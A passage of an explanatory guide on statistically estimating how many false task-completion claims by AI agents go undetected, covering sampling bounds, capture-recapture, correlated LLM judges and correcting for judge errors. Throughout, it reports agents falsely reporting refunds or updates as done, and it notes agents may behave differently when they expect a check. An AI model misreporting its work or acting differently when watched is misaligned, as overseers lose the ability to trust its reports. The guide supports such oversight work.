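It can also be a mistake to respond to failures by checking only later work. In a plan that Wald and Wolfowitz proposed in 1945, the inspector checks one item from each segment of a large group and, if too many are defective, examines all the remaining segments. The segments already sampled go through, even though the defects came from them. Hryniewicz reports that a later version, which examines the whole group, has a lower cap on the defects that get through.

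To find the cause, the company can follow the log from the false claim back to the first wrong step. In the headphones case, the payment tool returned "request accepted" and a subagent reported this as "refund issued". The company should then test the explanation. If expired cards are the only cause, a random sample of refunds to valid cards from the same weeks should have no higher rate of false claims than usual. A higher rate would mean there is a second fault.

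These extra checks need their own tally, as hand-picked claims do. *CARE* (2026) describes an inspection system for customer-service agents that keeps separate queues and totals for routine inspections and special investigations. Suppose the company finds 24 false claims in its random sample of 600, then checks 60 refunds to expired cards and finds 40 more. Pooling the results would make its false-completion rate appear to be 9.7% instead of 4%.

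The last step is to check that the repair works on claims that nobody used to design it. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) shows why, using programs written to reproduce how a simulated system behaves. Of 650 programs that perfectly matched their original sample of data, 40 failed on a fresh sample of the same size. Even a fresh sample can miss a rare fault. In the same study, 60 programs lacked a rule because their original data contained no example of it. 35 of them failed on the fresh sample because it included an example, and the other 25 passed because it did not.

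A random sample may therefore not be enough to test the repair. If 1% of refunds go to expired cards, a random sample of 149 refunds has a 22% chance of including none of them. The company should check new refunds to expired cards specifically, and also check a random sample of all refunds in case the repair has broken something else.

The company should choose both sample sizes beforehand. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) permits extra sampling only if the plan provided for it or the test remains valid when results are checked repeatedly. If the evidence for an update is inconclusive, the old version stays in place. Similarly, if the results don't settle whether the repair works, people should keep handling the affected refunds. Once the repair has passed, the company should start with stricter checks than before the failure, as *MIL-STD-1916*,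 a later military standard, requires when sampling resumes after a stop.

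## Estimating how many false completions remain undetected

The company can accept a batch without knowing how many false completions are still in it. Suppose its agents claim to have made 9,000 record updates in a month, and a reviewer draws 300 of these claims at random and finds them all true. This example assumes for now that the reviewer makes no mistakes, though real reviewers do. Some of the other 8,700 claims may still be false. If 0.5% of all 9,000 claims were false, there would be 45 false claims, and a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time.

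The usual margin of error doesn't help here because it is calculated from the spread of results in the sample. All 300 results are identical, so the formula gives a rate of zero with a margin of error of zero. Auditors often have this problem because most of the items they examine are correct. According to the National Academies Press's *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Kenneth Stringer's plan for Haskins & Sells was one of the first workable solutions. It let an auditor draw a reasonable conclusion about the total error even when every sampled item was correct.

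### How high the rate could be after a clean sample

The company can instead work out which false-completion rates would make a clean sample unlikely. If a share p of the claims is false, the chance that n random checks find only true claims is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 checks, the bound is 0.99%. At any higher rate, the company would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no false completions. A rate of 0.99% would mean about 86 false completions among the 8,700 unchecked updates. The finite-batch formula gives 87.

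Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as some surgeons were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of operations. They advise using it only for more than 30 cases. The rule gives 10% for 30 cases, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and 30% for 10 cases, where the exact bound is 26%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

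The same arithmetic applies to safety tests in which testers send an AI model harmful requests and count the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a harmful-answer rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers. For record updates, where a check costs $15 and a false completion costs $20, that much precision would cost far more than it could save.

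The bound is the top of the plausible range, so the company shouldn't budget as if 86 updates were false. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior (how likely each rate seemed before the sample) and updates it using the sample results. Suppose every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at first. After 300 clean checks, the average rate, weighted by the updated probabilities, is 1/302, or about 29 false completions among the 8,700. A manager whose agents had produced almost no false updates for a year could justify a lower estimate.

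### When the sample contains false claims

Now suppose the reviewer finds 4 false claims among the 300. The best estimate of the rate is 4/300, or 1.3%, which implies 116 false completions among the unchecked updates. The upper bound is the rate at which the company would have only a 5% chance of finding 4 or fewer:

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(300, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(300 − k) = 0.05

The solution is 3.0%. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound, or the exact bound, because it uses the binomial formula rather than an approximation. Its true confidence level is at least 95% and often higher. A spreadsheet can calculate it with BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x), where x is the number of false claims found.

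| False claims found in 300 | Best estimate of false completions among the other 8,700 | 95% upper bound on the rate | Upper bound among the other 8,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99% | 86 |
| 1 | 29 | 1.57% | 137 |
| 2 | 58 | 2.08% | 181 |
| 3 | 87 | 2.56% | 223 |
| 4 | 116 | 3.03% | 263 |

These bounds put the whole 5% risk at the upper end. If the company also wants a lower limit, it splits the risk between the two ends, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.4% for 4 in 300.

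A tester can also use the exact bound to choose a sample size. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for AI systems that control a simulated robot. To show with 90% confidence that a system fails in less than 5% of runs, a tester needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one failure, or 105 with two. The tester has to choose one of these sizes in advance, because checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of error here too. If the tester started with 45 runs and extended the test to 77 and then 105 whenever there were too many failures to pass, a system that fails in 5% of runs would pass about 18% of the time instead of 10%.

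### Combining groups that were checked at different rates

The company will probably check a larger share of its migrations than of its record updates, because each failed migration costs so much more. It then can't simply add up the results. Suppose a month's checks turn out as follows:

| Type of task | Claims | Checked | Chance of being checked | False claims found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
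| Record updates | 9,000 | 300 | 1 in 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Refunds | 2,500 | 250 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Data migrations | 500 | 100 | 1 in 5 | 4 | 20 |
| All | 12,000 | 650 | | 18 | 240 |

The last column multiplies each false claim found by the inverse of its chance of being checked, so a false update counts as 30, a false refund as 10 and a false migration as 5. The total is 240, or 2.0% of all claims. The company has found 18 of these, so about 222 remain undetected. Dividing 18 by 650 would give a rate of 2.8%, which is too high because the company checked a larger share of claims in the groups with more failures.

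This method is called inverse-probability weighting. It works because each false update has a 1-in-30 chance of adding 30 to the estimate and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds one on average. Auditors do something similar under Stringer's plan, where a $1,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. The auditor therefore divides each error by the size of its invoice before scaling up.

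Large weights make the estimate less stable. If the reviewer had found one more false record update, the total would have risen by 30. The standard error of the estimate of 240, its typical distance from the truth, is about 66, and the record updates account for nearly four-fifths of the variance. The method also can't correct for a group that nobody samples, because a claim with no chance of being checked has no weight. Every group therefore needs some random checks, including groups that look safe.

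Adding up the upper bounds for separate groups exaggerates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several rule-of-three bounds gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5% implies. Suppose all 650 checks had found no false completions. The finite-batch formula gives bounds of 87 false updates, 28 false refunds and 13 false migrations, which add up to 128. But for all three groups to contain that many, the company would have had to be unlucky in every group. The right bound for the total is 87. That many false updates would go undetected about 5% of the time, and the same number would be more likely to be detected if some were refunds or migrations, because the company checks a larger share of those.

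### Sampling what a search has discarded

Lawyers have a similar problem when a court requires their client to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. They search by keyword or with software that learns to recognise relevant documents, and nobody reads the documents the search rejects. To estimate how much the search missed, they check a random sample of the rejected documents, which are known as the null set. The share of the null set that is relevant is called elusion.

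In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether a drug company should have to check a random sample of the documents that a keyword search did not return. The company objected to the cost, but the court found the sample reasonable and proportionate, partly because the company had offered no evidence of that cost.

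The company with the AI agents could test a screening program in the same way. Suppose the program flags 600 of the 9,000 record updates as suspicious, and reviewers check all 600 and find 120 false. They then check a random sample of 300 of the 8,400 updates that the program passed and find 3 false. Elusion, the share of passed updates that are false, is 1% in the sample, so the program let through about 84 false updates and caught 120 of roughly 204, or 59%.

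An elusion rate of 1% doesn't show what share of the false claims the program caught, because even a useless program will have low elusion if false claims are rare. The estimate of the share caught is also much less precise than the estimate of elusion. With 3 false claims in a sample of 300, the 95% interval is about 0.2% to 2.9% for elusion, but 33% to 87% for the share caught. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses people who sell and promote legal search tools of hiding this problem. It argues that even a sample of 2,400 documents gives only a coarse estimate of the share found, which may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

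People can easily misread these results, as happened in a 2023 patent dispute, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. One side had discarded 590,706 documents. It sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro, the court's special master, calculated that about 530 relevant documents remained in the pile, which had since grown. An extra keyword search then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro thought this raised questions about the sample's reliability. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if the lawyers did everything correctly. Favro had better reasons for also ordering a review of 50 more documents that another search had found. That search targeted relevant emails, and reviewing so few documents would take little work.

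Reviewers also shouldn't keep searching until a sample gives the answer they want. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) proved in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that lawyers tend to stop too early if they follow the common rule of stopping as soon as their sample suggests they have found the target share of relevant documents. In their simplest example, where the target is half of the relevant documents in a large collection, lawyers with a sample of ten would on average stop after finding 45%. If the company adjusts its screening program after a bad result, it therefore needs a fresh sample to test the new version, as it does after repairing an agent.

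*Acceptance sampling using judgmental and randomly selected samples* (Sego, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) presents a Bayesian model for buildings contaminated with a lethal agent, where experts pick the riskiest spots to test and inspectors sample the others at random. If every test is clean, the model gives the probability that nearly all the untested spots are safe too. The company could use such a model for suspicious and ordinary claims, but the estimated probability would depend on how much riskier the model assumes the suspicious ones are.

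### Comparing two independent searches

The overlap between two searches can also show how much both have missed. Suppose one program looks for false completions by comparing records and another does so by reading transcripts. Reviewers confirm everything the programs flag. The first program finds 40 false completions and the second finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second program found 20 of the first one's 40, so it seems to catch about half of all false completions. Its 30 should then be half of the total, which would be 60:

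estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Between them, the programs found 50 different false completions, so about 10 remain undetected. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every false completion is equally easy to find. If some are hard for both programs to find, the estimate will be too low. Suppose there were 100 false completions, and 40 of them left no trace in either the records or the transcripts. The programs would still find 40 and 30 of the remaining 60, with 20 found by both, and the formula would give a total of 60.

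Software engineers have tested the method on human inspectors. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) compared its estimates with the known defects in eight requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions were those that accounted for some defects being harder to find than others, and their typical error was 5% to 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates and propose a correction based on past experience.

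The problem may be worse if both searches use language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent.

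Suppose two models each missed 8% of 1,000 false completions, and their misses had the same correlation of 0.56. Both models would miss the same 48 or so. Capture-recapture would estimate that number at about one, because the sets of false completions they caught would overlap almost completely.

Using models from different developers may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in the newer study, leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which were much less accurate. For false completions, giving the two searches different evidence would probably work better, such as the payment processor's records for one and customers' complaints for the other. Even then,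 the company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Failures that share a cause

The bound of 86 false updates assumes that the reviewer drew each of the 300 claims separately. If an agent updates many records in one session, and most of the work of a check is reconstructing that session, the reviewer may prefer to draw 30 sessions at random and check 10 updates from each. But updates from the same session often succeed or fail together, as tables in the same migration do, so the later checks in each session add little information.

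The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if claims from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always share the same result. If the reviewer checks m claims from each group, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for separately drawn claims by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, the 1 is the claim's own variance, and each of the m − 1 other claims from its group adds r. With groups of 10 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 checks then give as much information as 300/3.7, or about 81, separately drawn ones. If all 300 are clean, accounting for the grouping raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 3.6%, and the number of false updates that may remain from 86 to about 316.

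This conversion is approximate because the chance of a clean sample depends on exactly how the failures cluster. The beta-binomial, a common model of clustering, gives a bound of 2.3% for the same r, so 3.6% is on the cautious side. A bigger problem is that a clean sample contains no information about r, so the company has to estimate r from earlier samples that contained failures. If it has none, it can assume the worst case, r = 1, and count the sample as 30 checks, which gives a bound of 9.5%.

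Drawing 300 updates separately from the full list avoids the problem, even if the failures are heavily clustered. With r = 0.3, the company would need 1,110 checks in groups of 10 to get the same bound as from 300 separate checks, so it should check whole groups only if that makes each check much less work.

The same formula applies when several judges check one claim. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten open-weight judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. When the researchers used the panel to test whether one set of answers was better than another, up to 28% of comparisons showed a statistically significant difference if every vote was counted as a separate observation, but not if each item was counted once. So if three models each review the same 100 refunds, the sample size is still 100.

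### What a passed check implies about a large piece of work

Sometimes a single false claim spoils the whole, as when one corrupted table makes a migration unusable. The company then needs to know whether there are any failures at all, and this is much harder to show with a sample. *More Claims, Less Evidence*, published in October 2026, analyses the problem for AI-written documents. Suppose a share s of documents is entirely reliable, and each of the others has N claims, of which f are false. A reviewer checks n claims at random and passes the document if all of them are true. An unreliable document passes with probability q, and the chance that a document which has passed is reliable follows from Bayes' rule:

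q = C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)

P(reliable, given a pass) = s / (s + (1 − s)q)

Suppose half of all documents are reliable, each of the others has two false claims, and the reviewer checks five claims per document. If each document has 10 claims, an unreliable one passes 22% of the time, and a document that passes has an 82% chance of being reliable. If each has 80 claims, an unreliable one passes 88% of the time, and a document that passes has only a 53% chance of being reliable, compared with 50% before the check. To keep that chance at 80% or more, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For at least 90%, the reviewer has to check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

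This is consistent with the earlier finding that protection depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the batch. That finding is about rates, whereas here the number of false claims stays at two as the document grows, so the rate falls from 20% to 2.5%. When the researchers kept the rate at 20%, the probability fell only from 82% to 76%. For record updates, the company can tolerate a few failures, so it needs a bound on the rate.

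The researchers tested their formula on documents they assembled from statements with known labels, and the results matched it closely. This was expected because the simulated reviewer drew claims at random and never erred, as the formula assumes. The tests don't show how many false claims real AI-written documents contain. A user would also have to guess s and f, and the answer depends heavily on both.

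### Reporting the result

After 300 clean checks, a manager can claim a 95% probability that fewer than 1% of updates are false only by assuming a prior for the rate. The upper bound alone doesn't support this claim, because it is calculated from the probability of a clean sample at a given rate. Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, wanted companies to be able to make this kind of statement in their advertising, so they supplied a prior in which every possible number of errors is equally likely. For a database of 300 records, they calculate that 50 clean checks justify claiming a 95% probability that the error rate is below 5%. With the same kind of prior, the bound for the company's 300 checks would fall only from 0.994% to 0.990%, but the manager would have to defend the assumption that an error rate of 90% was as likely beforehand as one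 of 1%.

A report should also give the number of checks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers publish test results and points out that a reported 0% may have been rounded down, as it would be with two failures in 500. To interpret a count, readers also need to know how the tester chose the cases and what counted as a failure. One developer, for example, counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts.

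Finally, the report should name the period, because the bound applies only to the claims from which the reviewer drew the sample. Future claims may differ, especially if the agents' behaviour depends on whether they expect a check. For the record updates, the company could write:

Agents reported 9,000 record updates as complete in March. A reviewer compared 300 of them, drawn at random after the month had closed, with the saved database records and found none false. Assuming the check is error-free, we can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 86 of the other 8,700 were false.

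## Correcting for checks that make mistakes

The company's statement about its record updates assumes the check never makes a mistake. Real checks pass some false completions and flag some true ones, and both kinds of mistake distort the estimated rate.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose 50 of the month's 2,500 refund claims are false, a rate of 2%. To save money, the company has a language model read every transcript. The model flags 35 of the 50 false claims, so its sensitivity (the share of false claims it flags) is 70%. It passes 2,401 of the 2,450 true claims, so its specificity (the share of true claims it passes) is 98%.

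The model read everything and still missed the 15 claims, which is an example of what auditors call nonsampling risk. The PCAOB tells auditors that planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. A company that relies on a language model has no reason to assume the risk is negligible until it has measured the model's errors.

Researchers studying AI judges often treat success as the positive result, which reverses these terms. A "false positive" is then a failure that the judge passed, and the sensitivity to failures is 100% minus the false positive rate.

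### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The model flags the 35 false claims and 49 true ones, a total of 84, or 3.4% of all refunds. This means 58% of the flags are false alarms, and the flagged rate is well above the actual rate of false claims, which is 2%.

If the company knows how often the model errs, it can work backwards. Let p be the true false-completion rate and q the share of claims flagged. The flags consist of the false claims that the model catches and the true claims that it wrongly flags:

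q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

q = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

Solving for p:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refunds, this is (0.0336 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0136 / 0.68, which is 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. The correction estimates how many claims are false but doesn't identify which ones. It also fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the check then flags the same share of true claims as false ones, and the flagged rate doesn't depend on how many claims are false.

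Errors in the check also make acceptance sampling less reliable. The earlier plan, which checks 313 claims and allows up to two false ones, was meant to reject only 3% of batches with a 0.2% false-completion rate. If this model did the checking, it would flag 2.1% of the claims in such a batch, and the company would reject 96% of these good batches. The simplest remedy is to have a person confirm each flag before it counts. False alarms then don't count toward the limit, but the company still has to allow for the false claims that the model misses. With a sensitivity of 70%, the company needs 448 checks instead of 313 to keep the same protection against a 2% false-completion rate.

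### When most flags are false alarms

The correction works poorly when false completions are much rarer than false alarms. If 0.2% of refund claims were false, the model would flag about 12.8 claims in a random sample of 600, on average. If none were false, it would flag about 12. Chance typically shifts the count by 3 or 4, so the company couldn't tell the two situations apart. If the model flagged only 10, the formula would give a rate of −0.5%.

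Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the formula often gives negative rates. A common response is to report zero instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a program that judged whether pairs of review comments made the same point. The program's specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers recorded a rate of zero whenever it flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. Such a zero means only that the program flagged no more pairs than false alarms alone could explain.

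An early survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the researchers' updated estimate of the share of people infected was 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, before they weighted it to match the population. One reanalysis gave an interval of 0% to 2.1%. It put the test's specificity between 98.8% and 99.8%, and at 98.8%, false alarms alone would make 1.2% of tests positive.

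Izbicki and colleagues mainly object that people treat a check's error rates as known when they are estimates too. Suppose the company tested its model on 200 true refunds and 100 false ones, and the model passed 196 of the true ones and caught 70 of the false ones. If these error rates were exact, the company could infer from the 84 flags that between about 1% and 3% of refunds were false. Allowing for the small test widens the range to between zero and nearly 5%. Almost all of the extra uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because a month contains 49 true refunds for every false one. To estimate a low rate, the company should therefore test its model on many more true completions than false ones.

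A computer can calculate such a range by simulation. The study of AI reviewers redrew its sample of papers 10,000 times, and each time it also drew a sensitivity and specificity at random from the range its test supported. It then kept the middle 95% of the results as the range.

If people confirm every flag, only the sensitivity matters. The 300 clean checks of record updates gave an upper bound of 0.99%. With a sensitivity of 70%, the bound rises to 1.4%, or about 128 of the 9,000 updates. If the company knows only that the sensitivity is at least 55%, the bound rises to 1.8%, or 161 updates.

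The company can get a rough upper limit on the false-alarm rate without testing anything. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, a study of mass testing in Slovakia, assumed the worst case, that every positive result was a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate could be no higher than the lowest share of positive results in any county. By the same reasoning, if the model flags 1% of refunds in a good week, its specificity is probably about 99% or higher.

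Error rates also need to be measured again when the agent changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B grade biology answers from two other models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator in the correction, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. The smaller this denominator, the more the correction magnifies any mistake. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

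### Language models that read transcripts

Advani tested five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judged about 300 of the customer-service runs, including roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones, under five conditions:

- It read the whole transcript.
- It read the transcript without the agent's closing message.
- It worked through a checklist of completion criteria.
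- It saw only the customer's requests and the output of the tools.
- It went through the transcript turn by turn.

Advani measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best configuration, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agent never had, didn't help.

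Advani attributes the failure to confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Better evidence for this explanation is that four of the five judges did slightly better when the closing message was hidden.

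Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld and treats it as a second failure, but this result is weak evidence of how well judges detect false completions. The test compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. The task had failed in every run, so a perfect judge of completion would mark every run as failed and score 0.5.

The customer-service result is sound, but its judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models wouldn't necessarily judge better. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) upgraded an existing judge of web tasks from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. The upgraded judge passed 10% of failures, down from 45%, but it rejected 44% of successes, up from 24%.

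Rosset and colleagues improved results more by changing the procedure. Their verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, because a model that also sees what the agent did tends to fit the criteria to the agent's behaviour. It then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. On two sets of web tasks that people had labeled, it caught 99% and 92% of failures but passed only 68% and 69% of successes. If it did as well on the company's refunds as on the first set, it would flag about 830 of the 2,500, and 49 or 50 of those would be false. It would be useful as a first screen, but having a person review every flag would be very expensive.

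### Judges that inspect the result

Some newer judges can look at the system itself as well as the transcript. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that inspects the machine after the agent has finished, by reading files, querying databases and looking at the screen. It treats the agent's completion message as a claim to be tested, and never as sufficient evidence that a requirement was met. They compared it with an ordinary judge that ran on the same model and saw only the record of the run:

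| Tasks | Verifier: sensitivity | Verifier: specificity | Ordinary judge: sensitivity | Ordinary judge: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 92% | 88% | 85% | 70% |
| Desktop software (OSWorld) | 86% | 71% | 72% | 75% |
| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 95% | 60% | 75% | 60% |

The verifier's specificity looks poor partly because it abstained on 18% to 30% of runs and the researchers counted each abstention as a rejection. When it gave a verdict, it was right 89% to 95% of the time. A company could have a person check the claims it abstained on.

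The sensitivities in the table cover all failed runs. The verifier rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent falsely reported success. Failures that agents report as successes may therefore be harder to catch than other failures, so a company should measure sensitivity on those failures specifically.

Other studies also support inspection. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' *AJ-Bench* (2026), access to the environment raised two models' scores by about 13 points, to 72 and 77 out of 100, on a measure that combines how many successes a judge recognises with how often its passes are correct. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without access, so a strong model without access can match a weaker one with it. *OpenComputer* (2026) uses programs that check the exact state of an application. These agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a language-model judge. For refunds, a short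 program that reads the payment processor's records is therefore likely to be more accurate than any judge.

When a check still needs a language model, a program can do part of the work. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether agents had overclaimed, but a program first listed the files each agent had opened, so the model only had to compare the agent's report with that list.

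A judge that inspects the run can still be swayed by suggestion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four tool-using judges a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, then failed the run because the note said the expert had failed it. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

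A one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful corrections, where a note fixed a mistaken verdict, from 30% to 12%. The researchers would prefer judges that weigh such notes properly to judges that never see them. But the company needs independent verdicts to measure its error rates, so it should keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's instructions when it does this.

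### Cheap verdicts on everything, careful checks on a few

The company can also use prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require calculating the model's sensitivity or specificity. The model gives a verdict on every claim, and the company corrects for the model's mistakes by carefully checking a small random subset.

Suppose the model flags 84 of the 2,500 refunds, and reviewers carefully check a random 300. The results for those 300 are:

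| Model's verdict | Claims checked | Found false |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 6 |
| Passed | 286 | 2 |
| All | 300 | 8 |

The careful checks alone give a rate of 8/300, or 2.7%. But the model flagged 4.7% of this sample and 3.4% of all refunds, so the sample happened to contain a larger share of suspicious claims than the full set. The basic version of the method subtracts the difference of 1.3 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 1.4%.

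That correction is too large, because many flags are false alarms. A refined version adjusts the size of the correction to how informative the flags are. With yes-or-no verdicts, this means estimating the number of false claims separately for flagged and passed claims. In the sample, 6 of the 14 flagged claims were false, which implies 36 among all 84 flagged claims. Of the 286 passed claims in the sample, 2 were false, which implies about 17 among all 2,416 passed claims. The estimated total is 53 false claims, or 2.1%.

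Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the basic version is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these standard errors for the company's model, with a true rate of 2% and 300 careful checks:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, with error rates estimated from the 300 checks | 1.4 |
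| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | 1.0 |
| Careful checks alone | 0.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined version | 0.7 |

With such a mediocre model, both the Rogan-Gladen correction and the basic version are worse than ignoring the model. The refined version is as precise as about 400 careful checks alone, so the model's verdicts save roughly 100 checks, worth $1,500. A model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.8% would at least halve the standard error of the careful checks.

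The method is valid no matter how bad the model is, provided the careful checks are correct and reviewers draw them at random from the same claims. It requires new careful checks every month. The Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse old error rates, which takes less work, but Fiedler's results show that this is risky after the agent has changed.

### Human reviewers

People make these errors too. In visual-search experiments, such as those using X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who sees one false refund in every 50 may also miss a larger share, although reading payment records is a different task.

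Rosset and colleagues' study shows how much people can miss when they check agents' work. At least two trained annotators judged each of 106 web tasks, first on their own and then after seeing the AI verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers say the verifier had pointed out failures the annotators had missed.

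Annotators may instead have changed some of their verdicts because they deferred to the AI. The researchers didn't show them deliberately wrong verdicts, so nobody knows how many they would have accepted. A company that gives its reviewers AI verdicts can run this test itself by occasionally showing them a wrong one. It should also have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's, as the annotators did, so that it has an independent judgement to compare with the AI's.

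### Measuring what a check misses

To measure sensitivity, the company needs claims it knows to be false, and it can't get enough of them from the flags alone. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* discusses this problem in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who tested positive, so the missed cases aren't counted.

One way to find a check's mistakes is a blind second check, in which another reviewer judges a random sample of claims without knowing the first verdict. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people re-judged 100 runs that a language model had already assessed and agreed with the model on 87 (95% interval, 79% to 92%). High agreement, like low elusion, proves little when failures are rare. If 2% of an agent's refund claims are false, a check that passes every claim will agree with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time.

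Blind second checks are also an expensive way to find missed failures. In the refund example, the model passes 2,416 claims, 15 of them false. Carefully checking a random 300 of the passed claims would cost $4,500 and find about two of the false ones.

Planting failures in the queue takes less work and also shows what share of failures reviewers catch, which is their sensitivity. The company copies the records of a genuine refund, deletes the payment from the copy and leaves the agent's message unchanged. It then adds these cases to the queue unmarked. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their sensitivity on these cases is 70%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 82%. Planted failures should be about as rare in the queue as real ones, or reviewers may become more alert than usual. The company must also leave them out when it calculates the false-completion rate.

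It should also plant matching cases without errors, because a check can catch every failure by rejecting everything. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did this when it reviewed eight planned retail actions at once.

Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. Their designers can include only failures they have thought of, and probably favour clear-cut ones such as a missing payment. A real failure has often got past the agent's own checks, and its cause may be a subtle misreading of policy. Editing a record to plant a failure may also leave traces, such as a balance that no longer adds up.

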